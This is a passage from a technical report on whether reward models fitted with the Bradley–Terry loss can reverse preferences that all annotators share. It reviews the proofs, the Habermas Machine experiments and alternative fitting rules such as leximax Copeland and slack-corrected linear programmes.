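The construction again begins with a pair of identical responses and the best rewards for the whole set. Hollender and Kraiczy build a network with w parallel creases that returns these rewards exactly. The network's output depends only on x + y and increases as x + y falls, with slope −1 in the first strip, −M in the second, −M² in the third, and so on, for some M > 1. They then fill each strip with many responses, no three on a line.

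What remains is to show that any other network with the same rewards must also slope downwards near the pair. A network of width w divides the plane into at most

q = 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2

flat regions, by a known result on how many pieces w lines can cut a plane into. Each strip contains 3q responses, so at least three of them fall in the same region of the competing network. A flat surface is fixed by its height at three points that are not on a line. The competing network must therefore have the same slope as the constructed one somewhere in every strip.

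That requires w different slopes from only w hidden units. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, unless M takes one of finitely many exceptional values, the competitor can do this only if all its creases are parallel to the original ones. At least w − 1 of the creases must lie between the strips to change the slope from each strip to the next. This leaves at most one crease, which cannot bend the surface near the pair without changing a reward that has to match. So every best-fitting network has the same downward slope near the pair.

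The last step moves one of the identical responses by δ · (1, 2). All the annotators prefer the moved response because it has more of both features, but the network's reward for it is lower by about 3δ. The bound on the parameters is needed here because a network's loss is not convex in them. Confining them to a closed and bounded region ensures that a small shift leaves all the best networks close to the old ones. Any bound that allows the constructed network works, but how small δ must be may depend on the bound.

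The number of responses in this proof is 3wq + 3, which grows with the cube of the width.

| Width | Learned parameters | Responses in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 66 |
| 10 | 41 | 1,683 |
| 100 | 401 | 1,515,303 |

For a network of width 4,096, the proof would need about 100 billion responses, far more than any dataset of human comparisons contains. This does not show that wide networks are safe on realistic data, because fewer responses might be enough for a counterexample. For polynomials of degree 10, the corresponding number was more than eight times the number needed. The theorem also applies only to the best possible fit, and training may end at a worse one, which could respect the unanimous pair or reverse others.

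Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on a frozen embedding, and even to transformers of a fixed architecture, under the same conditions on the loss and with suitable parameter bounds.

### A fixed class and a growing set of responses

Both theorems fix the class of reward functions before choosing the responses. Nasipuri and colleagues summarise the polynomial result by saying that enlarging the reward class does not help. This is true only if the larger class is fixed before the responses are chosen. For a given set of responses, a large enough class always helps. With 100 responses, polynomials of degree 99 can assign the responses any scores, wherever they lie, so no unanimous pair can be reversed. If the responses are in general position, degree 13 is enough, because a polynomial of that degree has 105 coefficients including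 the constant.

Halpern and colleagues trace the failure to shared parameters, which couple the scores of different responses. A fixed class of reward functions allows only a limited number of independent adjustments, so coupling becomes unavoidable as responses are added, and the existing scores partly or wholly determine the score of each further response. An adversary who knows the class can then use disputed votes to set the function's slope at some point and place a pair of responses there whose unanimous ranking opposes that slope.

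The reversal happens because the rewards that would minimise the loss if each response could be given any score are outside the class, and the nearest reward in the class may rank the unanimous pair the wrong way round. A shortage of rankings is not the cause. Ge and colleagues note that the number of rankings a linear reward can produce grows only as a power of the number of responses, with an exponent that depends on the number of features. For 20 responses with two features, it is at most 380 out of about 2.4 quintillion. But with linear annotators, at least one of those rankings agrees with every unanimous preference, and the same holds for the polynomial classes, which contain all the linear rewards.

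Making the class large enough for the dataset has a cost of its own, because free scores protect only the responses in the comparisons. Remove (δ, δ) from the quadratic example, which leaves (0, 0), (1, 1), (1.1, 1.1) and (2, −2). Four responses that do not share a line have free scores under a quadratic reward, so the fit ranks every unanimous pair in the data correctly. Along the diagonal it is

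reward = −9.30t + 10.59t².

A new response at (0.5, 0.5) then has a reward of about −2.0, while the response at the origin has a reward of 0, although both annotators would prefer the new one. The linear fit to the same comparisons has weights of about (1.26, 0.59) and gives the new response a reward of about 0.9. It matches the votes less closely, but it correctly ranks every pair on which these two annotators would agree, including pairs nobody has compared.

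## How often reversals occur in data and how much they matter

The counterexamples prove that reversals can happen, but not how often they do. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. The most direct evidence on frequency comes from Nasipuri and colleagues, who fitted linear rewards to rankings by real people. Their Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous pairs.

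### Rankings from the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an AI system from Google DeepMind that writes statements meant to capture the common ground in a small discussion group. Its public dataset contains 2,710 small elections. In each one, five people ranked four AI-written statements on one question. For each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues drew 500 of these questions at random, giving them 2,000 statements. A standard text encoder turned each statement and its question into 768 features, and a single weight vector had to score all 2,000 statements.

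People ranked statements only against others on the same question, so each trial has 3,000 compared pairs (six per question) out of about two million possible pairs. For comparison with the Bradley–Terry fit, Nasipuri and colleagues also solved a linear programme to look for weights that depart rarely and only slightly from unanimous and majority preferences.

| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry fit | Linear programme |
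|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% (± 0.53) | 0.44% (± 0.35) |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% (± 0.62) | 1.72% (± 1.21) |
| Both kinds together | 17.51% (± 0.56) | 1.39% (± 0.98) |

For these percentages to be consistent, about a quarter of the pairs, or some 760 per trial, must have been unanimous. (If all five people had voted at random, one pair in sixteen would have been unanimous.) The Bradley–Terry fit therefore reversed about 17 unanimous pairs per trial, and the linear programme about 3.

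Both methods return a linear reward on the same features, so the gap between their results shows that most of the Bradley–Terry reversals were avoidable. Probably all of them were, because there are fewer unanimous pairs than features. Unless the pairs' difference vectors are linearly dependent in a way that rules it out, some weight vector scores the winner higher in every pair. The same would be true of 760 pairs with randomly chosen winners, however, so this is little evidence of how well linear rewards suit human preferences.

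Fitting a separate score to each statement would have reversed none of the unanimous pairs. All five people rank all four statements in each question, so the comparisons within a question are complete and the win-count proof applies. The reversals appear only when one weight vector has to fit 500 questions.

### How much of the gap is due to the loss

It is harder to say how many of the 17 reversals are due to the Bradley–Terry loss itself. Nasipuri and colleagues kept every weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry optimiser after at most 100 iterations, and the theorem has neither limit. A cap on the weights can cause a reversal even with a single annotator, and an optimiser that stops early may return weights that are not the best fit.

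The linear programme had the same cap on its weights, but the cap probably mattered much less because the programme requires reward gaps of only 0.00001. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.39 for a 4-to-1 vote and keeps falling as the gap grows for a unanimous one, so minimising it takes much larger weights.

The comparison also changes with the number of features. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the experiment, again with 500 questions, after compressing the 768 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the responses vary most. The percentages of unanimous pairs reversed were as follows.

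| Features | Bradley–Terry fit | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 (uncompressed) | 2.24% | 0.44% |

In every compressed version, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the linear programme. A likely reason is that the programme penalises contradicting a 3-to-2 vote as much as contradicting a 5-to-0 vote. In the Bradley–Terry loss, when two rewards are equal, the gradient from a 5-to-0 vote is five times as large as that from a 3-to-2 vote between the same responses. With few features, neither method can satisfy every preference, and the programme reverses more of the unanimous ones in order to satisfy bare majorities. At 500 features it reversed 16% of the non-unanimous majority preferences, against 26% for the Bradley–Terry fit. The 2.24% and 0.44% in the main experiment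 are therefore specific to the uncompressed features, and don't show that Bradley–Terry fitting generally reverses more unanimous preferences than the linear programme.

The rows with fewer features may be closer to practice. The four responses to each question have three independent reward gaps, so 500 questions have 1,500. The main experiment has about one feature for every two of these gaps, while the 150-feature version has one for every ten. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on roughly 33,000 prompts, each of which contributes at least one independent gap, so an embedding with 4,096 features would have at most one feature for every eight gaps. If the Habermas results carried over, which nobody has shown, a linear fit would reverse around 8% of unanimous pairs, though some of those reversals might be unavoidable.

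All these percentages count reversals on the same comparisons the methods used for fitting. With 768 weights for 1,500 independent gaps, the linear programme can match many votes that another five people would have cast differently, especially the 3-to-2 splits. Only a test on held-out questions could show whether its weights are better for scoring new responses.

The experiment also does not test the theorem's exact setting, which requires linear annotators. In the Habermas data, each ranking covers four statements, and a linear reward with 768 features can fit any ranking of four statements. The linearity assumption would restrict the rankings only if the same person had ranked statements across many questions, and a single linear reward might not fit those rankings. The results come from only one dataset and one text encoder.

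### Simulated annotators with growing disagreement

In a second set of experiments, Nasipuri and colleagues controlled how much annotators disagreed. They gave each of 50 responses 25 random features and used a random linear reward to produce a reference ranking. They then drew rankings for eleven simulated annotators from the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair that it orders differently from the reference. At a dispersion of 0, every annotator has the reference ranking, and at 1, all rankings are equally likely.

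Over 20 random datasets at each level of dispersion, the linear programme had the lowest average rate of reversals, both for unanimous pairs and for other majority preferences. The Bradley–Terry fit had substantially higher rates, and the difference grew with disagreement. One would expect this if the disputed pairs determine the weights and the unanimous pairs are then ranked by those weights.

However, the results for strong disagreement are based on very few unanimous pairs. When all rankings are equally likely, eleven annotators agree on a given pair with probability 1/1,024, so the 1,225 pairs formed by 50 responses include on average only 1.2 unanimous pairs, which are unanimous by chance. The simulated annotators' rankings are also not linear, even though the reference ranking is. With 50 responses and only 25 features, a linear reward is very unlikely to be able to produce a randomly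 disturbed ranking, so some of the reversals may have been unavoidable.

### Reward models and 21 written principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) made a related measurement using full-size reward models. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that collected principles for a chatbot from members of the public. For each principle separately, they asked GPT-4o which of two responses followed it better, allowing it to answer that neither did. They call the result a consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.

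On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, three reward models opposed the consensus in 21% to 23% of cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the range was 13% to 18%. These rates are several times higher than in the Habermas experiment, but they show that human labels often conflict with the principles as GPT-4o applies them, not that the loss reverses unanimous preferences. The reward models learned from those labels, which opposed the consensus in 28.9% of cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would have had the same rates. Testing whether the loss causes reversals would require fitting a reward model to GPT-4o's votes under each principle and counting how often the model opposes a unanimous vote.

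### Are the reversed pairs too similar to matter?

The proofs place the two responses of the unanimous pair very close together, so one could object that it doesn't matter which ranks higher. Halpern and colleagues give some support to this view. A language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few main answers, with variants that differ in wording, order or length, and annotators' preferences among such variants are usually not what the reward model is meant to capture. The reward gap is also small, with c1 only 0.010 above c0 in the four-response example with δ = 0.02. If the starting model generates both equally often, training with β = 5 makes it generate c1 about 5% more often than c0.

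Similar features do not always mean similar quality, however, as the nearly identical correct and faulty programs in RewardBench show.

More seriously, the same weights, (−0.021, −0.470) in the example, score every other response. A new response at (1, 1) has more of both features than c1, which is at the origin, so all three annotators would prefer it. But its reward is −0.49, while c1's is 0. With β = 5, the trained model generates c1 about 12 times as often as the new response if the two were equally likely before training. The error in reward grows in proportion to the distance between the responses, so comparing near-copies shows its direction but not how large it can get.

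The problem gets worse as the near-copies become more alike. As δ approaches zero, the reversed gap disappears, but the weights approach (−0.165, −0.686), which give the response at (1, 1) a reward of −0.85. The ratio rises from 12 to about 70. The size of the reversed gap in the training data therefore does not reliably indicate the harm.

How much harm training does depends on which responses the language model can produce. The following calculation is original to this report and uses the limiting weights. If the features of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, reweighting the responses by exp(β · reward) moves the mean by βΣθ and leaves the covariance unchanged.

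If the two features vary independently, each with variance 1, training with β = 5 raises the reward but lowers the mean of the first feature by about 0.8 and the mean of the second by 3.4. Each of the three annotators values one of these features, so all three are worse off on average.

If the features have a correlation of −0.985, as they do in the disputed comparisons, the same weights raise the mean of the first feature by about 2.6 and lower the mean of the second by about 2.6. The majority gains and the third annotator loses, much as one would expect from a 2-to-1 vote. If the correlation is above the break-even point of about −0.24, everyone loses.

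The reversed weights do little harm as long as the language model's responses show the same trade-off as the comparison data, with one feature improving as the other worsens. They become harmful when the model can improve or worsen both features at once, because the comparisons contain almost no information about such changes.

### Is unanimity too rare to matter?

Large groups seldom agree completely. If each annotator independently prefers a to b with probability 0.9, five annotators all prefer a about 59% of the time, but a hundred do so less than once in 30,000 pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this about human raters, which is one reason they apply the theorem to written principles instead. With only three principles, one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

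About a quarter of the Habermas pairs were unanimous among five people. Buyl and colleagues found conflict among 21 principles on only 15% to 20% of pairs. But they count a pair as consensus even if only one principle favors a response and the other 20 are neutral, and the remaining 80% to 85% also include pairs on which all 21 are neutral. Strict agreement among all 21 must be much rarer.

The theorem assumes that every judge compares every pair, which also fits principles better than people. A language model can apply every principle to every pair, but judging every pair would be far too much work for human raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, according to a description that Buyl and colleagues quote, the model draws one principle at random for each comparison. If every principle is equally likely, the expected loss is proportional to the loss when every principle judges every pair.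 Random draws add noise, but with enough of them the best fit approaches the one for complete comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom even if perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. They argue that a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible consensus.

The fit can also reverse large majorities that are not unanimous. Suppose the four-response example has thirty annotators. Seventeen have weights (1, 0), ten have weights (0, 1), and three have weights (1, −2). The last three rank c1 above c0 but otherwise vote with the majority. All the disputed pairs still split 2 to 1, while c0 now beats c1 by 27 to 3. The threshold for δ rises from about 0.052 to about 0.066, because the votes for c0 over c1 have less effect on the fitted weights. The fit therefore reverses this nine-to-one majority over a wider range of δ than it does a unanimous one. The fault is easier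 to recognise in the unanimous case because no annotator's preference could justify the result.

### Reward models that train the embedding

The linear theorem assumes a fixed embedding, but developers often train the embedding together with the final layer. If this joint training reaches a minimum of the loss, the final layer's weights are the best ones for the resulting embedding, because otherwise changing them alone would lower the loss. The finished model is therefore a best linear fit on its own features, as in the theorem. However, the counterexamples depend on where the embedding places the responses, and joint training can change those positions.

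The optimum condition shows which way they move. The derivative of the total loss with respect to the feature vector of a response is

(expected wins − observed wins) · θ.

When the embedding is trained, a response that wins more often than the model predicts moves in the direction of θ, which raises its reward. In the four-response example with δ = 0.02, c0 has about 1.5 more wins than the model predicts and c1 about 1.5 fewer, so training the embedding would counteract the reversal by raising the reward of c0 and lowering that of c1.

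If training could move each response's embedding independently, it would reach a minimum only where every response's expected wins equal its observed wins (or where θ is zero). The same condition holds for free scores, and it rules out reversals when the comparisons are complete. Real training falls between this case and one with frozen embeddings. All responses pass through the same network, so an update that moves one text usually moves similar texts similarly, and near-copies are the hardest to separate. A large network may still be flexible enough to separate every pair in its training data, but this would not guarantee that it ranks new responses correctly.

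Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem about networks with one hidden layer covers a simple case of trained features, because the hidden units' outputs serve as an embedding that training adjusts along with the final weights. They offer only a conjecture for deeper networks and transformers. The experiments do not show whether it holds, because Nasipuri and colleagues used a frozen text encoder, and Buyl and colleagues examined reward models that had not been fitted to the principles' votes.

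## Fitting methods that respect unanimous preferences

When each annotator's reward is linear in the features, some linear reward ranks every unanimous pair correctly. Several methods are guaranteed to return such a reward, but each either requires information that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does not need or lacks some of that method's properties.

### Averaging the annotators' own weights

The most direct method is to fit a separate weight vector to each annotator's comparisons and average the vectors. The average passes the cone test, so it ranks every unanimous pair correctly, including pairs that nobody has compared.

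An annotator's choices reveal only the direction of their weight vector, so the developer must choose its length. Any positive lengths preserve unanimous preferences, but changing them can change how disputed pairs are ranked. In the four-response example, two annotators have weights (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Their average, (2/3, 1/3), ranks c2 and c3 above c1, as the majority does. Multiplying the third annotator's vector by 10 changes the average to (2/3, 10/3), which ranks both below c1. In both cases, c0 stays above c1. Giving every vector a length of 1 is a reasonable default, since no annotator then counts for more than another.

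The method needs a lot of data from each annotator. Suppose someone has compared fewer pairs than there are features, and the difference vectors are linearly independent. For almost any further pair, some weight vectors that match all of this person's answers score one response higher, and others score the other higher. With 4,096 features, a few dozen answers therefore determine very little about the person's other preferences without further assumptions. This is less of a problem for written principles, which a language model can apply to any number of pairs.

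Each individual fit must also preserve its annotator's preference. A tight cap on the weights can reverse a preference even with only one annotator, and averaging does not correct an error that all the individual fits share. Ge and colleagues mention individual fits for a different purpose, to complete each annotator's ranking so that a voting rule can use it.

### Constraining the Bradley–Terry fit

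A developer can keep the Bradley–Terry loss and forbid reversals. The fit then minimises the usual loss subject to

θ · a ≥ θ · b + m

for every unanimous pair in which a is the preferred response. The constraints are linear and the loss is convex, so the problem is still convex. With linear annotators it always has a solution, because multiplying any annotator's v by a large enough number satisfies all the constraints.

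The margin m has to be positive because, if m is zero and the unconstrained fit reverses a pair, the best permitted weights lie on the boundary of the permitted region, where at least one unanimous pair is tied. The four-response example with c0 at (0.02, 0.02) shows this. The figures are original calculations, and the loss is the total over 18 comparisons.

| Required lead of c0 over c1 | θ₁ | θ₂ | Total loss |
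|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.021 | −0.470 | 11.728 |
| 0 | 0.178 | −0.178 | 11.739 |
| 0.001 | 0.198 | −0.148 | 11.742 |
| 0.01 | 0.381 | 0.119 | 11.773 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 2.78 | 13.06 |

A small margin barely increases the loss here, but a margin of 0.1 increases it greatly because the two responses are so close together that only large weights can separate their rewards by that much. The loss then exceeds 12.48, its value when all weights are zero, and c2 falls below both c0 and c1, against a two-thirds majority. Making the margin proportional to the distance between the two responses would avoid this.

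The constraints guarantee the unanimous order only for the pairs they apply to. With a required lead of 0.001, a new response at (1, 2) gets a reward of about −0.10 and c1 gets 0, even though all three annotators would prefer the new response.

The method also depends on knowing which pairs are unanimous. If five annotators agree about a pair but each mislabels one comparison in twenty, their recorded votes will all match only about 77% of the time. When the votes don't match, the pair loses its constraint. Sparse data can also add false constraints, because a pair with a single vote looks unanimous. Enough false constraints can leave the fitting problem without a solution.

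### Leximax Copeland, one position at a time

Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule. Copeland's rule gives each response one point for every other response that it beats by majority, and ranks the responses by their points. A linear reward may be unable to produce that ranking, so their rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds the closest available ranking from the top down:

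1. Compute every response's Copeland score and list all the unanimous pairs.
2. Take the response with the highest score and test whether some θ ranks it first while ranking every unanimous pair correctly.
3. If no such θ exists, test the response with the next highest score, and continue until one passes. That response takes first place.
4. Keep the places already filled and repeat the test for each later place.

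Each test is a linear programme that looks for a θ with a gap of at least 1 on every required pair. The weights are the θ found by the last successful programme.

Another example from the paper, with seven responses and three features, illustrates the rule. Six responses lie on the axes, at distance 1 from the origin in each direction, and the seventh, a*, is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three linear annotators each rank a different positive-axis response first and a* second. A majority prefers a* to every other response, so it has the top score of 6. But its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is less than the largest weight in absolute value. One of the axis responses always has a reward equal to that largest absolute value, so a* fails the test for first place. The response at (1, 0, 0), with a score of 5, passes. Then a* passes the test for second place, and the others follow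 in order of their scores. The resulting ranking contradicts a majority on only one pair.

With linear annotators, the rule can always fill the next place in the ranking, and it respects unanimity by construction. Some response can take first place because each annotator's own ranking satisfies all the unanimous pairs. After each place is filled, the θ that passed the test for that place also ranks the remaining responses, so at least one of them can take the next place.

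Ge and colleagues prove three more properties of the rule. If a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking, because the Copeland scores follow it and every first test succeeds. A response that a majority of annotators rank first also comes first in the output. If an annotator moves the winning response up in their ranking, it still wins.

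The rule violates separability, which requires that if a rule outputs the same ranking for two groups of annotators, it also outputs that ranking for the combined group. Copeland's original rule violates it too.

For m responses, the rule requires solving at most m(m + 1)/2 programmes, each of which includes all the unanimous pairs. For 2,000 responses, the limit is about two million. The rule also requires the majority direction for every pair, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating by sampling.

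A less obvious drawback is that a large gap between two rewards need not mean a large majority, because any weights that produce the right ranking are acceptable. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of these gaps, so two acceptable weight vectors may train quite different language models. The two vectors may also rank new responses differently, and neither has to lie in the cone.

### Why majority directions are not enough

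Copeland's rule uses only the direction of each majority, so it treats a vote of 3 to 2 like a vote of 5 to 0. Ge and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.7) that every rule that returns a linear reward and uses only majority directions violates Pareto optimality on some dataset. The leximax version would therefore do the same without its explicit unanimity constraints.

The proof uses nine responses, four features and five annotators. Eight of the responses lie on the axes, at distance 1 from the origin in each direction, and the ninth, c*, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). As in the seven-response example, c* beats every other response by majority, but no linear reward can rank it first. Its reward is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the axis responses receives that full amount. So some response x ranks above c* unless the rule sets every weight to zero, which ties all the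 responses.

The votes can be arranged so that this is a mistake. Every annotator ranks one of the four positive-axis responses first and c* second, so responses on the negative axes are always below c*. If nobody ranks x first, everybody prefers c* to x. For each positive-axis response, Ge and colleagues give a set of five linear rankings in which it never comes first. All four sets have the same majority direction on all 36 pairs, so the rule returns the same reward for each of them, including the set in which every ranking puts c* above x.

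Ge and colleagues consider a loss that penalises the reward for contradicting a majority of any size, rather than for contradicting each individual vote. This loss is attractive because it always recovers the majority's ranking when a linear reward can produce it. But if it breaks ties consistently, its output depends only on which option each majority prefers, so the theorem rules it out as a repair.

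### Why counting every vote can still fail

The linear Kemeny rule does use the size of each majority. It chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes among those a linear reward can produce. Its loss, which is 1 for a contradicted vote and 0 otherwise, is not convex, so the theorem about convex losses does not determine whether the rule respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that it satisfies separability and recovers any majority ranking that a linear reward can produce, but violates Pareto optimality.

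Their counterexample has twenty responses, seven features and six annotators. The following seven inequalities explain it:

θ₁ > θ₂, θ₂ > θ₃, θ₃ > θ₄, θ₄ > θ₅, θ₅ > θ₆, θ₆ > θ₇, θ₇ > θ₁.

The seven inequalities form a cycle, so no θ satisfies all of them. The inequality θ₁ > θ₂ determines the order of responses 1 and 2, and each of the other six determines the order within a separate group of three responses. All six annotators satisfy θ₁ > θ₂, so they all prefer response 1 to response 2. Each annotator violates exactly one of the other six inequalities, a different one for each annotator.

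Ge and colleagues do not give the vote count. A reward that breaks only θ₁ > θ₂ contradicts six votes on responses 1 and 2. It also disagrees with each annotator on the three pairs in the group that annotator reverses, which adds 18 votes and brings the total to 24. A reward that breaks one of the other inequalities can match one annotator completely, but it disagrees with each of the other five on two groups, or six pairs, for a total of 30. The rule therefore ranks response 2 above response 1, even though all six annotators prefer response 1.

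Kemeny's rule respects unanimity when every ranking is available. Here the linear reward can't produce every ranking, and the rule reverses a single unanimous pair because that contradicts fewer votes than reversing a whole group of pairs. Adding the unanimous pairs as constraints prevents this, but Ge and colleagues show that the rule then loses separability. Finding a Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard in general.

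### A small correction for each response

Leximax Copeland returns nothing if no linear reward honours all the unanimous pairs, which can happen when annotators are not linear. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by adding a correction to each response's reward, which they call slack:

r(c) = θ · c + ε_c.

Since every response has its own correction ε, this reward can produce any ranking. The method uses a linear programme to minimise the sum of the corrections' absolute values, while requiring the preferred response to lead by at least η in every unanimous pair and in as many majority preferences as possible. The programme also keeps each weight between −1 and 1, because larger weights could reduce the corrections needed without making the reward any closer to linear.

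Majority preferences can form cycles, and no ranking satisfies all the preferences in a cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore order the responses by how many others beat them, starting with the fewest, and drop every majority preference that contradicts this order. This never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b, and every response that beats a also beats b, so a has fewer defeats and comes before b.

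The corrected reward satisfies Pareto optimality whether or not the annotators are linear. But each correction applies to only one response in the dataset, so developers can use only θ · x to score the language model's new outputs. This linear part may reverse pairs that the corrections had fixed.

Minimising the corrections does not necessarily produce the best linear part. In an example from the paper, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one annotator ranks them, from best to worst, −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the programme gives a weight of about −0.016 and corrections totalling 3.03. Without the corrections, this weight reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive weight would reverse only two.

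A third version of the programme therefore also penalises the linear part. It minimises

sum of |ε_c| + λ · sum of max(0, η − θ · (a − b)),

where the second sum covers all the preferences that the programme enforces. At λ = 0 this is the previous programme. With λ = 30, the example yields a weight of about 0.016, which reverses two pairs, and the corrections rise to 4.95. The penalty measures how far each gap falls short of η, so it only approximates the number of reversals. Counting them exactly would require integer variables, which make the problem much harder to solve.

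Even with a large λ, the linear part is not guaranteed to respect unanimity. Every unanimous preference is also a majority preference, and the programme treats the two alike. If the method counts defeats regardless of the majority's size and breaks ties consistently, its weights depend only on the direction of each majority preference. Theorem 3.7 then applies, so the linear part fails to respect unanimity on some dataset of linear annotators. The paper's guarantee still holds because it covers only the corrected reward. Separate constraints on θ for the unanimous pairs would remove the problem whenever a linear reward can satisfy those constraints.

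The total correction helps diagnose the features. If it is zero, the linear part satisfies every enforced preference. If it is positive, either no linear reward satisfies them all or η is too large for weights between −1 and 1. On the Habermas data, with η = 0.00001, the corrections in the version with the penalty totaled about 0.0025. With all weights at zero, they would have had to total up to about 0.02.

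The programmes were also quick to solve in that experiment, taking about 5 minutes without the penalty and 12 with it, compared with 50 for the Bradley–Terry fit.

### Choosing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the linear reward and the loss but change the data. Their result assumes that the comparisons' difference vectors have length 1 and cover all directions uniformly, and that every annotator judges every direction. If at least two annotators' weight vectors point in different directions, the best fit then respects every preference on which all annotators agree, including preferences about responses outside the data. The loss must be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie, and the Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

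The proof relies on symmetry. When no direction is more common than any other, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the annotator's v. For a fixed length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if θ reverses some direction x that everyone prefers, one can turn θ towards x, without changing its length, so that its angle to every annotator's v shrinks. This lowers every annotator's loss, so θ was not the best fit. In the earlier diagram, with annotators at 0 and 60 degrees and θ at 80, turning θ to 70 degrees brings it closer to both.

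For the Bradley–Terry loss, one can work out the direction of the fitted weights exactly. The optimum condition says that the average of σ(θ · x) · x over all directions equals the average of p(x) · x, where p(x) is the share of annotators who prefer x. By symmetry, the first average points along θ, and each annotator's contribution to the second points along that annotator's v, with the same strength for everyone. So θ points in the direction of

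v₁/‖v₁‖ + … + vₙ/‖vₙ‖.

Under these conditions, ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting gives the same ranking as scaling each annotator's vector to length 1 and averaging the results, but it doesn't require estimating the individual vectors or knowing who cast which vote.

The same formula shows why majority consistency can still fail. If 60% of annotators have weights (1, 0) and 40% have (0, 1), the fitted weights point along (0.6, 0.4). If one response's features minus another's equal (1, −2), the first response gets the lower reward, although 60% of annotators prefer it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this failure for a broad class of strictly convex losses, but doubt that it is a defect. Full majority consistency would require the reward to follow the larger group entirely and switch to the other group as soon as that group's share passed one half.

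Hollender and Kraiczy note that the result still holds if the difference vectors vary in length within a bounded range, as long as the distribution of lengths is the same for every direction and every annotator. The result can fail when length depends on direction. In their counterexample, directions are uniformly distributed, but vertical difference vectors are slightly longer than horizontal ones, so the vectors' tips trace an ellipse. Two nearly opposed groups of annotators, one slightly larger than the other, agree on only a narrow range of directions, and the fit reverses some of these shared preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy used GPT-6 to complete this proof and then verified it themselves.

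The counterexample comes from a revision with a narrower claim than the version published at ICLR 2026. Nasipuri and colleagues cite the published version and say its result requires only that comparison directions be uniform over a sphere. The revised abstract also requires equal lengths and restricts the claim to "an idealized setting".

A developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This leaves every linear annotator's preferences unchanged. In the four-response example with δ = 0.02, it changes the fitted weights to about (2.3, 1.8), and c0 correctly ranks above c1. However, a comparison between two trivial variants of an answer then counts as much as one between two very different answers, and a labeling mistake in the first counts as much as one in the second.

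Uniform directions are much harder to achieve, and equal lengths are not enough without them. Suppose the data contain only the differences (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), both of length 1, and annotators with weights (1, 0) outvote those with (0, 1) by 2 to 1 on each. The fitted weights are about (0.50, −0.50), so the model ranks the origin above (1, 2), although every annotator prefers (1, 2).

Developers can only compare responses that a language model produces. In an embedding with thousands of features, the differences between these responses may barely cover many directions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis to look for such gaps, then giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons there. They have not yet derived how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.
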